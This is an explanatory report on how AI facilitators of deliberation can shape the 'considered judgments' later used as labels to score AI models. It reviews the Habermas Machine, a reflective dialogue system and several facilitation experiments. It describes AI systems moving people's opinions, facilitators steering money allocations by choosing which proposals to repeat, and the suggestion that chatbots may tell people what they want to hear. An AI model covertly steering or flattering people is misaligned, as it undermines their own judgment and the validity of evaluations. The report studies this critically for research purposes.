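# Circularity when AI-assisted reflection produces the labels used to test AI

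## What does it mean to test an AI against people's considered judgments?

Researchers can test a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on how well it predicts what people conclude once they have thought a question over. Suppose a woman says in a survey that her country should stop building two nuclear reactors. The researchers give the model her answer, age, occupation and party, and it predicts what her answer will be after she discusses the question with other citizens for an hour. She then has the discussion and answers again, and the researchers compare her second answer with the prediction. They score the model by repeating this comparison across many people and questions.

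The *tested model* is the one whose predictions the researchers score. The woman's second answer is a *reflective label*, a judgment that a person or group gives after reflection or deliberation and that the test treats as the correct answer. In machine learning, a "label" is the correct answer attached to a test item. The *facilitator* is the person or AI system that questions or informs the people who are reflecting, summarises for them, or mediates between them. A problem arises when the facilitator and the tested model are the same system or closely related systems.

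Similar tests already exist. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreates South Korea's 2017 public deliberation on whether to finish the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. Six current models each played 498 respondents to the first survey. The simulated citizens gave an opinion, read summaries of both sides, debated in groups of six and answered again. Among the real panel members who picked a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59.2% at the end. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, between 10 and 29 points away from the panel. Copying the panel's first answers would have missed by about two points, so a score on such a test means little unless it is compared with the score for predicting no change. The organisers released individual answers only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could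 compare group shares but could not check whether a model had correctly predicted which people would switch.

A model can reproduce what people think without being able to predict how their views will change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested both abilities using 72 questions from America in One Room, a 2019 gathering of 526 American voters. GPT-5.1 reproduced the voters' starting opinions plausibly. But on questions about the opposing party, its simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile on a 0-to-10 scale after a balanced briefing, while the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile. The comparison is loose because the real voters also met and talked, whereas the simulated ones only read. Newer models have also surpassed those in the study.

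Two further experiments are closer to the single-person case. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 1,001 people stated an attitude, considered the opposing view and answered again, and a simulated "twin" of each person went through the same steps. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) built twins of 341 people from demographic and personality data, and found that the models were more easily swayed by other people's opinions than the humans were.

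### Why a first answer will not do

People's first answers are easy to collect, and a researcher could score a model against them, but people often give them with little thought. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance". One person's view hardly affects policy, so she has little reason to spend time on the facts or face the trade-offs. Ordinary polls then record impressions of headlines. When people have time to think, their answers can change a lot. In a 2011 event on Korean unification, the share of South Korean participants who favoured humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. These are selected results, and the totals sometimes barely change, as in the Shin-Kori case.

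*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry about individuals. A person may later regret an action that satisfied her preference in the moment, or come to affirm one that felt burdensome. The paper therefore judges outcomes by her preferences at some later time. It adds that any measurement has to specify how to elicit the later view and which parts of the past count as open to revision.

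That requirement makes a reflective label unlike most answers in a test. The correct answer to a sum exists before anyone works it out, but the woman's considered opinion doesn't exist until she has reflected. On the view in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new situations form their preferences by reflecting, rather than uncovering ones they already had. So the researcher has to run a process to get the label, and a different process might yield a different one. The same woman could take one side after an hour with a leaflet and the other after three days with expert witnesses.

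### How a deliberative poll produces a label

The best-established human process for forming considered judgments is the *deliberative poll*. Organizers survey a random sample of people, then survey them again after they have received a balanced briefing, discussed the issue in moderated small groups and questioned experts. The political scientist James Fishkin originated the idea in 1988, and Stanford University counts over 150 such polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

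The organisers draw a random, representative sample and survey it on the issue. They then send the participants briefing materials that lay out the arguments for and against each proposal, according to Fishkin and Robert Luskin, a research adviser at Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy. The participants meet, traditionally for a weekend, to talk in small groups under trained moderators. Each group works out questions, and competing experts and politicians answer them in a plenary session. Finally, the participants answer the original survey questions again.

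Some polls add checks. The Shin-Kori organisers also surveyed the panel between the study phase and the three-day session. The share for resuming construction was 59.3% by then, so nearly all of the small net movement came before the session began. A 2021 poll on climate and energy, the subject of *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), had 962 people deliberate while a separate sample of 661 answered essentially the same surveys without deliberating. The organisers could use the second group to separate the effect of the event from that of whatever else happened in those weeks.

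*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes the method as giving a picture of "what the entire public would think under good conditions". That public is hypothetical, since most people will never deliberate, so the claim depends on the quality of the sample and the conditions. The method's proponents accept that the conditions need constant questioning. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use past deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, but they concede that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing, which nobody can do from a neutral standpoint.

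For a test of AI, the timing of the two surveys matters as much as the sampling. In the three online polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, participants took the first survey before they saw any briefing and the second after the final plenary. The difference between the surveys therefore reflects the combined effect of the documents, the other participants, the experts and the moderator. If one of these sways participants, its influence ends up in the label, and researchers cannot tell from the two surveys alone where it came from.

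### Why researchers turn to AI facilitators

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count over 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums worldwide and describe them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. They report that technologists, practitioners and funders consistently pitch AI as a way to make the work cheaper and faster, but they warn that too much automation removes the effort that makes deliberation worth having.

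Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground, takes seconds where human mediators took several minutes. It worked with groups of up to five. Human mediators can still compete at that size, but none could combine a thousand written opinions. Stanford's online platform reaches large numbers of people differently, by dividing them into video groups of about ten and moderating the groups automatically. It ran 104 such groups in the 2021 climate poll, and participants rated it at least as highly as they had rated human moderators in other projects.

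Test builders face the same pressure. The 2021 poll took nearly a thousand people to produce answers to 72 questions on one subject. A researcher who wants new labels each year for hundreds of questions across many subjects will struggle to pay for them at that rate.

### Where a facilitator can touch the label

An AI facilitator can affect the final judgment at six points. Some systems work at only one of them.

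- *Choosing the information.* Tessler and colleagues envisage an AI "expert on tap" that picks the relevant facts from vetted material or from the web. A fact that it leaves out may never enter the discussion.
- *Asking the questions.* A model can interview a person about her values or ask her to clarify an answer. A question need not contain an argument to have an effect: "What would this cost your grandchildren?" and "What would this do to your electricity bill?" send her thoughts to different places.
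- *Supplying arguments.* Here the facilitator acts as a discussion partner and gives reasons of its own. This is the most visible route, and Hewitt and colleagues found that such conversations do shift people's policy views.
- *Drafting the statement people endorse.* A model can turn several opinions into one text and invite the group to approve it. People may accept wording that is close enough to their view, and the label then records the model's wording. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners who see an AI summary handed back to a group as "what you said" liken it to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own words.
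- *Showing a prediction.* Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants what the system predicts they will prefer, so that they can correct its mistakes. Some may correct it. Others may take the prediction as a hint about what someone like them ought to think.
- *Deciding when reflection ends.* The Habermas Machine stopped after a fixed two rounds, which gives it no discretion. A facilitator that can stop when it likes has a good deal. Suppose the woman is so torn that each time someone asks her she is equally likely to say "resume" or "halt", whatever she said before. A facilitator that asks up to three times, and stops as soon as she says "resume", will record "resume" in seven cases out of eight without having offered her a single reason.

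A system's design determines how many of these points it occupies. Stanford's platform manages a speaking queue with 45-second turns, nudges quiet members and leads the group through an agenda, but it polls the members on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on. Its makers call it "AI-assisted" because the group decides when to stop. Even so, a rule about who speaks next has some effect on which arguments the others hear.

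### Circularity and label independence

Suppose the tested model runs the woman's hour of reflection, and that it has a *lean* towards resuming construction. A facilitator's lean is the answer it tends to move people towards, whether or not anyone has instructed it to. The lean can affect the model's prediction, because the model treats resuming as the answer a sensible person would reach after hearing both sides. It can also affect the conversation, because the same model selects the facts and words the arguments. When the woman changes her mind and favours resuming, the test records a correct prediction. With a human moderator she might have continued to favour halting, and the same prediction would have counted as an error.

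The test is then circular, because it compares a model's output with a judgment that the same model, or a similar one, helped to cause. The prediction may match the label because of insight into the woman or influence over her, and a researcher who has only the prediction and the label cannot tell which. A leaning that shapes both the prediction and the conversation is enough to cause this, even if she never sees the prediction.

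*Label independence* rules this out by requiring that neither the tested model nor any model that shares its lean influenced the label. Checking this requires knowing who or what took part in the reflection, because the answer alone doesn't show it. The Shin-Kori and America in One Room labels easily meet the condition because they date from 2017 and 2019, before any of the models later tested on them existed. A label that fails the condition may be the answer the woman would have reached anyway, in which case the facilitator did not distort the score, but the researcher can't assume this.

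A test is circular when the model being tested has influenced the labels. A more familiar fault in AI testing is that the answers were already in the model's training data. Old labels avoid circularity but not this second fault. When Jang and colleagues asked their six models directly what the Korean panel had recommended, all six correctly answered that it had recommended resuming construction. This does not seem to explain the study's results, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel. New labels are not in the training data, but they risk circularity because AI systems increasingly help run the reflection that produces them.

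Whether a label is a good judgment is a separate question from whether it can test a particular model. The woman may have learned true and important things from the AI, weighed them carefully and arrived at a view that she will still hold in ten years. Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbot conversations tend to move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, and they take this as a sign that the influence is broadly desirable. Her view would still be a poor test of the model that persuaded her. A hurried session with a one-sided leaflet and a domineering human chairman would produce a worse judgment, but no AI would have influenced it, and a model that predicted the result would have shown some knowledge of how people behave in such sessions. Whether people judge better without AI is also disputed. A more truthful and even-handed AI facilitator might well improve the judgment,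 but a researcher who wants to test that same model would still have to show that it had not influenced the label.

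## Where do models already help form the judgments they are scored on?

At least two published systems use a language model both to guide people's reflection and to predict the judgments they reach. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this with small groups, to help them find agreement. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, from the University of Waterloo, does it with one person at a time, to teach AI agents what that person values. Both projects also measured how accurate the predictions were. If those figures are taken as evidence that a model can predict considered judgments, it matters how much of the judgment came from the model.

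### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The machine works as a "caucus mediator", dealing with each member of a group in private, and the members never talk to one another.

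At the start of a session, about five people rate their agreement with several positions, such as "We should lower the voting age to 16", on a seven-point scale. They then take three questions one at a time, spending about 15 minutes on each. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, which averages 65 words, and the machine turns the opinions into a few group statements. The members rate and rank these statements, then write criticisms of the top-ranked one. The machine drafts revised statements in response, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. After all three questions, they rate the original positions again.

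Two language models produce each statement. Both are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, that the team trained further for this task. The larger one writes candidate statements from the members' opinions. The experiments used 16 candidates at a time, although Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 follow-up. The smaller one, the *personalised reward model*, takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicts, as a number, how much that member would agree with the candidate.

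The team trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If statements A and B get the numbers a and b, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Sorting all 16 numbers gives that member's predicted ranking, and the machine uses every member's predicted ranking as a vote in a simulated election.

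It counts the votes by the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If there isn't one, the method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has a strength of 7 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5, so A wins. The method suits a machine that writes many similar drafts, because two nearly identical statements don't split the vote.

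The machine repeats the simulated election for each statement it shows. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that members of the citizens' assembly described below saw four statements at a time. They therefore chose among texts that the reward model already expected the group to like. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts this use of predicted preferences with systems that ask people for their preferences directly. When the DeepMind team removed parts of the machine one by one, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result, so the model that predicts people's judgments is also a large part of the facilitator.

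### What happened to people's views

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The team trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. There was no criticism stage. In each round the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, and length raised the ratings, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, so professionals might have done better.

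For a test of AI, the more important result is that people changed their positions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. If all five members take a side, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one extra person joining the majority for every five groups. This is a net figure, and more people may have moved in directions that cancelled out. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

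A control experiment tested whether people had converged simply because they learned what others thought. Its 372 participants, in 75 groups, rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements. Their agreement did not change (the estimate was a fall of half a point). So the group statements mattered, but it may not have mattered that an AI wrote them. Groups converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and the team suggests that this kind of mediation may produce convergence whoever does it. That analysis was exploratory, and members in those rounds had also read a statement from the machine.

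Participants' own reports were consistent with the ratings. They said their view had moved closer to the group's after 30.1% of rounds and reported no change after 60.3%. When asked what best expressed their current perspective, they picked the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. In many rounds, people who said they had not changed their minds must therefore have chosen the machine-written statement over their own as the better expression of their view.

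The team repeated the procedure with 200 people recruited to represent the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. The assembly met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. It had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so members had little to read between their first and second ratings besides the machine's statements. Group agreement rose again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion had shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

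If the machine was biased on these questions, it could have caused such shifts. To test this, the team used a separate language model that converts text into numbers to place every statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then checked whether groups that read more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion moved further towards agreeing. They found no significant link and concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the estimated effect was 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, which is compatible with no effect and also with a substantial one. The check also relies on differences between the statements that groups saw, so it could detect little if all the statements on a question leaned the same way by a similar amount. A second assembly that discussed the same nine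 questions without the machine would have been a better comparison, but every group used the machine.

There is good evidence that the statements depended on what people wrote. In one experiment, the machine produced some revisions without seeing the group's criticisms, and members ranked these below the revisions that took the criticisms into account. An earlier version of the system passed a similar test. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although they thought the statements were about as well written. So the machine picks up what particular people think, and its predictions of their preferences probably rest partly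 on real understanding, but it can still influence them.

### How the team checked the reward model

The 2022 version has the fullest account of how well the reward model predicts preferences. Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate candidate statements and turned the ratings into pairs. For each pair, the reward model used the question and the participant's written opinion to predict which statement she preferred. The test questions had not appeared in training, and some were on 14 topics that the team had held out entirely. The model did better than six simple rules, such as picking the longer statement or the one that shared more words with the participant's opinion. A second round of training improved its accuracy by about one percentage point.

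For the 2024 version, Tessler and colleagues compared the reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model given only written instructions for the task. Both predicted people's rankings better than chance, and the reward model did significantly better than Gemini, according to *habermas machine*, a summary of the paper and its supplement on the forum LessWrong. Tessler and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model's training on people's preferences for this task, and add that no model is likely to predict those preferences perfectly.

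In both checks, people judged statements written by language models. The reward model's accuracy was therefore measured on machine-written text, some of which the reward model itself had selected. In the main 2022 comparison, for example, participants rated two statements from each of four versions of the system, and the reward model had chosen both statements from one of those versions.

This overlap doesn't necessarily inflate the score. Selecting the options gives a participant no reason to prefer one to another. It may even make the reward model's task harder, because several statements that it predicts she will like will be hard to tell apart. Reading the statements is more likely to influence her. They contain reasons as well as positions, and if she finds a reason persuasive, she may rank the statements differently than she would have based on her original opinion. She has also read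 and criticised a winning draft before she ranks the revised statements. Neither check measures how much this reading affects her rankings.

Participants in the human-mediator experiment voted between statements written by a person and statements written by the machine, so their votes allow a cleaner test of the reward model. If the model could predict those votes, that would at least show that its accuracy extends beyond machine-written text.

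### Which of the machine's outputs could serve as labels

A researcher could take several reflective labels from a Habermas Machine session, and the machine contributes differently to each.

| Output | What it records | What the machine contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating of the position | One person's agreement with a fixed sentence | The statements she read between the two ratings |
| First ranking | One person's order of preference among the first drafts | The options |
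| Second ranking | Her order of preference among the revisions | The options, and the draft she had just criticised |
| Final choice | Her preference between the two winning statements | Both options |
| Survey answer on what best expresses her view | Her own opinion or the group's statement | One of the two options |
| Winning statement | The group's common ground, in prose | The wording and some of the ideas |

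The second rating comes closest to the label from a deliberative poll, and she gives it without judging any text by the machine. A language model still had some part in the wording of the questions, because Chinchilla generated most of them from 175 examples the team had written, and people then vetted the results. As in the Shin-Kori case, a model could also score well by predicting no change, since participants reported none after most rounds. The people who changed their views are the informative cases, and the machine's influence is hardest to rule out for them.

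The winning statement is the most exposed of the six to circularity. The LessWrong summary reproduces a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first round mostly opposed compulsory voting and suggested that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion. No participant had proposed such investment. A test that treated the group's final text as its considered view would give a model credit for predicting a suggestion that the machine had added.

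The team has published its questions and the human feedback it used to train and evaluate the machine, and other researchers have begun to use the data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, for example, reuses the records of the citizens' assembly. Anyone could score a current model on the published data, but the answers date from 2023 and, like other old labels, may be in the model's training data. The model may also lean the same way Chinchilla did.

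In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opening opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a newer system in which an AI agent writes these too. The agent interviews a person, keeps a memory of what she said, and uses it to write her opinion whenever she takes part in a deliberation. She can edit the opinion, but if she doesn't, even the record of what she thought before the group deliberated is in a model's words.

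### How a dialogue teaches a model one person's values

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment also begins with an interview. Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law present it in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* as a way for a user to teach an AI agent what she means by a value such as respect. They built it on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Current models would probably predict better and might also be more persuasive.

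In the first study, 21 people watched a simple simulation of four characters on a grid of orchards containing apples and garbage. Each character owned one orchard. The participants decided whether the blue character was behaving respectfully. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone.

The system first shows the user a few scenes, chosen to differ as much as possible, and she judges each one and explains why. GPT-3.5 uses her answers to suggest which features of the scenes she may be relying on and others she could consider. She then explains why each feature does or doesn't matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed by then, she revises her answers. The researchers allowed only one round of revision to save time.

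The system then looks for the scene that GPT-3.5 is least certain how to judge on her behalf. For each scene, it takes the probabilities the model assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful" and calculates the uncertainty as one minus the difference between them. Probabilities of 95% and 5% give an uncertainty of 0.1, and 55% and 45% give 0.9. The user judges and explains the most uncertain scene, and the conversation ends. Conversations in the first study took 16 minutes on average.

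She labels 50 scenarios by herself only after this conversation. GPT-3.5 receives the whole conversation and predicts her labels on 20 of those scenarios. To test whether the reflective part helped, the researchers compared this method with a simpler version that used her judgments and explanations of the examples without the dialogue about features.

In the first study, the full system scored 68% and the simpler version 59% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the "respectful" and "disrespectful" scenes, so guessing scores 50%. In the second study, they scored 65% and 53% on ordinary accuracy. The size of that second difference is very uncertain because the study had only nine people, and the researchers put the range at 4 to 27 points.

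They also trained small neural networks directly on participants' labels. A network trained on 30 labels from one person predicted her remaining labels about respect with 59% accuracy, compared with 48% for a network trained on everyone's labels. The networks did much better in the car dilemmas, where the simplest type reached 79% when trained on one person's labels and 77% when trained on all nine people's, compared with 65% for the full system. But the dialogue needed far fewer examples, only four per person in the first study and six in the second. It was most useful where people disagreed and there was little data.

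### Did the dialogue inform the model or influence the person?

GPT-3.5 predicted labels that people gave after talking to it. The researchers write that the system's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped participants' respect definitions", and they name five participants, out of 21, who reconsidered their first ideas as a result. The researchers count this in the system's favour, as a sign that the dialogue made people reflect.

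The model also learned a good deal about each person from the conversation. Suppose a participant first says that the blue character is respectful as long as it stays in its own orchard. GPT-3.5 suggests that she might also consider whether it clears away garbage before picking apples. She agrees and uses this criterion to label the 50 scenarios, and GPT-3.5 predicts her labels correctly. The transcript and labels wouldn't show whether the suggestion drew out a concern she already had but had forgotten to mention, or gave her a criterion she would never have used otherwise.

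The comparison with the simpler version doesn't settle this, although both versions predicted the same labels. Only the full system had access to the part of the conversation in which GPT-3.5 made its suggestions. If a suggestion changed a participant's labels, the full system could predict the change and the simpler version could not. The gains of 9 and 12 points may therefore come both from information about what participants thought and from GPT-3.5's influence on it. The neural network results don't settle this either, because the networks learned from labels that people gave after the dialogue.

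Some of the results suggest that influence does not explain all of the gains. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their answers, the step meant for people whose ideas had changed. Suppose that the dialogue influenced only those people. To produce the whole average gain in the first study, it would have had to improve the predictions for each of the seven by 27 points, which is large but possible. In the second study, it would have had to improve the predictions for one person by 108 points, which is impossible, so information or chance would have to account for part of that gain. But the dialogue may also have influenced people who didn't revise their answers, since people can change their minds without noticing, or notice and not bother to go back.

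GPT-3.5 also did not pull everyone towards a single idea of respect. After the dialogue, participants' agreement with one another on the 50 scenarios was 0.336, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, which also suggests that participants had no shared definition. But GPT-3.5 based its suggestions on each person's own answers, so it could have moved different people in different directions.

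Accuracy on labels given after the dialogue is the right measure for the study as Blair, Larson and Law conceived it. They hold that people form such preferences by reflecting, and they regard helping people reflect as part of the system's job. If a user comes to care about garbage because of a suggestion, and still cares about it when she labels the scenarios alone, an agent that follows her new definition is doing what she wants. The measure becomes misleading only if someone cites the 68% as evidence that GPT-3.5 can work out what a person would conclude without its help.

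An additional group of participants could have shown whether the dialogue improved predictions by giving the model information or by influencing people's labels. These participants would spend the same 16 minutes reflecting on the scenes with fixed written questions and no AI, label the 50 scenarios, and only then have the dialogue with GPT-3.5. The model would then predict their existing labels with and without the part of the conversation about features. It would have the same kind of information about each person as in the original study, but its suggestions could not have affected the labels. If the dialogue still improved the predictions by about nine points, the original gain probably came from information. If most of the improvement disappeared, influence would be the likelier explanation.

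Changing the order could itself help or hurt the model. People who have just labelled 50 scenarios may describe their criteria more clearly, or the dialogue may lead them to abandon the criteria they used. The new group would also have to be fairly large. If its results varied as much as the first study's, 21 people would be enough to distinguish a gain of nine points from no gain, but not from a gain of five.

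## How far does an AI facilitator move what people conclude?

In randomised experiments, the effect of talking to a model has ranged from no detectable change in a group's decision to an average shift of about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The largest shifts came from models that researchers had told to persuade. A facilitator in a test of considered judgments would not normally be told to persuade, so experiments with neutral instructions are a better guide to its influence, although there are fewer of them and their results are harder to interpret.

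### Talking a policy over with a chatbot

The experiment behind DeliberationBench used neutral instructions. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and took 65 policy proposals from four past deliberative polls. Some concerned national politics, such as a wealth tax or new nuclear plants, and others how chatbots should behave. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, had a text conversation with one of six models, and rated them again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

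The researchers left the models close to their ordinary behaviour, giving them only one standing instruction, which was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could send a ready-made opening message asking the model to be a "discussion partner", or write their own. The average conversation lasted ten minutes.

About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about national politics and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they show how much individuals changed but not which way opinion went. They also include noise. A woman who wavers between 6 and 7 may answer 6 before the conversation and 7 after, and the study would record a one-point change even if the model had no influence on her.

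To allow for this, the researchers had about a quarter of the participants talk to a model about travel instead. The people who discussed the policies changed their views significantly more. But the paper plots the travel group's average without giving the number, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.94 and 1.30 is noise.

The movement also tended to be in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. If there were no real link, chance would produce an association this strong in only about one or two of every hundred such studies. The travel group showed no such pattern.

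Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the shifts came from discussing the issue with the model, not from people thinking about it independently. The travel group is weak evidence for ruling out independent thinking, because someone who spends ten minutes chatting about holidays has little chance to think about taxes. People who spent those ten minutes reading a leaflet or talking to a neighbour might have shifted just as far in the same direction. The experiment compares discussing a policy with a model to not discussing it at all, so it doesn't test reflection without AI.

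People's opinions moved closer together in the polls but became slightly more spread out after the conversations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around their average, fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so the models may not have caused it. There is better evidence that the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which stayed about the same after the conversations but had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls.

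Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. If they are right, a model could push a Democrat and a Republican in opposite directions. Its influence on each of them would then be larger than the change in the group's average.

How much people liked a model was also a poor predictor of its influence. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they judged, including how accurate and compelling its answers were. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected people's views.

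### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to comparing assisted and unassisted reflection, because the groups without a facilitator also deliberated. The study had 879 participants help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They worked in groups of three and considered three charities at a time. Each member privately proposed a split, the group discussed the proposals by text for five minutes, and each member then gave a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the actual donations, so members had a reason to converge.

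The main experiment, with 675 of the participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles with having no facilitator. In one role, the model summarised the discussion, under instructions not to suggest figures or introduce its own ideas. In the other, it looked for problems, such as a silent member or a group that had agreed without giving reasons, and stepped in briefly, often with a question.

Neither role significantly increased agreement. There was little room for agreement to rise, since at least half the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Members also revised their own splits by similar amounts on the study's measure of individual change: 14.7 without a facilitator, 15.4 with the questioner and 15.7 with the summariser. This suggests that most of the revision came from talking to the other members.

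Even so, the facilitators seem to have changed where some of the money went. The share members gave the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The 5.5-point drop was the largest effect the researchers found.

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. In one conversation from a smaller experiment that compared three models, a group was considering two animal charities and one for orphans. One member had proposed 40/40/20. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both proposals and noted that the second would leave the orphans with nothing, and the group settled on 50/50/0. The group might have ended there anyway, because all three members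 favoured the animals. But the example shows how a facilitator could influence a result without offering an opinion, by choosing which proposals to repeat.

The evidence for this steering is preliminary. The researchers designed the study to measure agreement, and they describe the charity-by-charity analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitator roles gave 18 comparisons, so about one would probably have passed the usual significance test by chance. The two results for the Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter test, but both used the same groups without a facilitator as their baseline. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to that charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. Members of a group also influence one another, so a test that treated their answers as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

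Participants preferred having a facilitator and, according to the paper, trusted the process more in the conditions where the steering occurred. Yet their average satisfaction after each round was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and the score for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Many people praised the facilitator for including everyone, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants' impressions to tell whether a facilitator influenced them.

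### A puzzle where the decision did not change

A facilitator can also change a discussion without detectably changing its outcome. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a *hidden-profile task*, in which each member has only part of the information and the group must combine what its members know to find the best answer.

The groups had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers wrote ten facts about each city, adding a point for each good fact and subtracting one for each bad fact. Across all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, selected so that Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. Members who voted for their own favourite would therefore choose the wrong city.

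Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a short reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The facilitators knew none of the facts about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. The researchers deliberately didn't ask GPT-4o to recommend a city.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of GPT-4o's groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o often addressed quiet members by name, and did so more than human facilitators.

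The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 30% of those with a human facilitator and 31% of those with none, and the differences were not significant. If the groups had simply added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Instead, they gave too much weight to facts about Myloria, perhaps because every member had started out preferring it.

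With about 70 groups in each condition, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the effect of GPT-4o between 23 percentage points fewer groups choosing Eldoron and 6 points more. GPT-4o also had little opportunity to push people towards a view of its own, because the cities were fictional and its only information about them came from the group. On a real political question, a model may have a lean before the discussion starts.

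### Looking for common ground or adding a missing view

The charity and city facilitators mostly worked with what the group had already said. A facilitator can also bring in arguments nobody has made. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared these two approaches with 16 master's students in the Netherlands, who discussed offshore wind power and compulsory home energy improvements in groups of four.

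Both facilitators used the model DeepSeek-V4 and sent one message after every two and a half minutes of discussion. The "supportive" facilitator summarised the common ground, pointed out remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise or a next step. The "deliberative" facilitator had profiles of typical Dutch citizens, based on a survey of more than 12,000 people. It picked a type of citizen whose views were missing from the discussion and presented evidence for those views.

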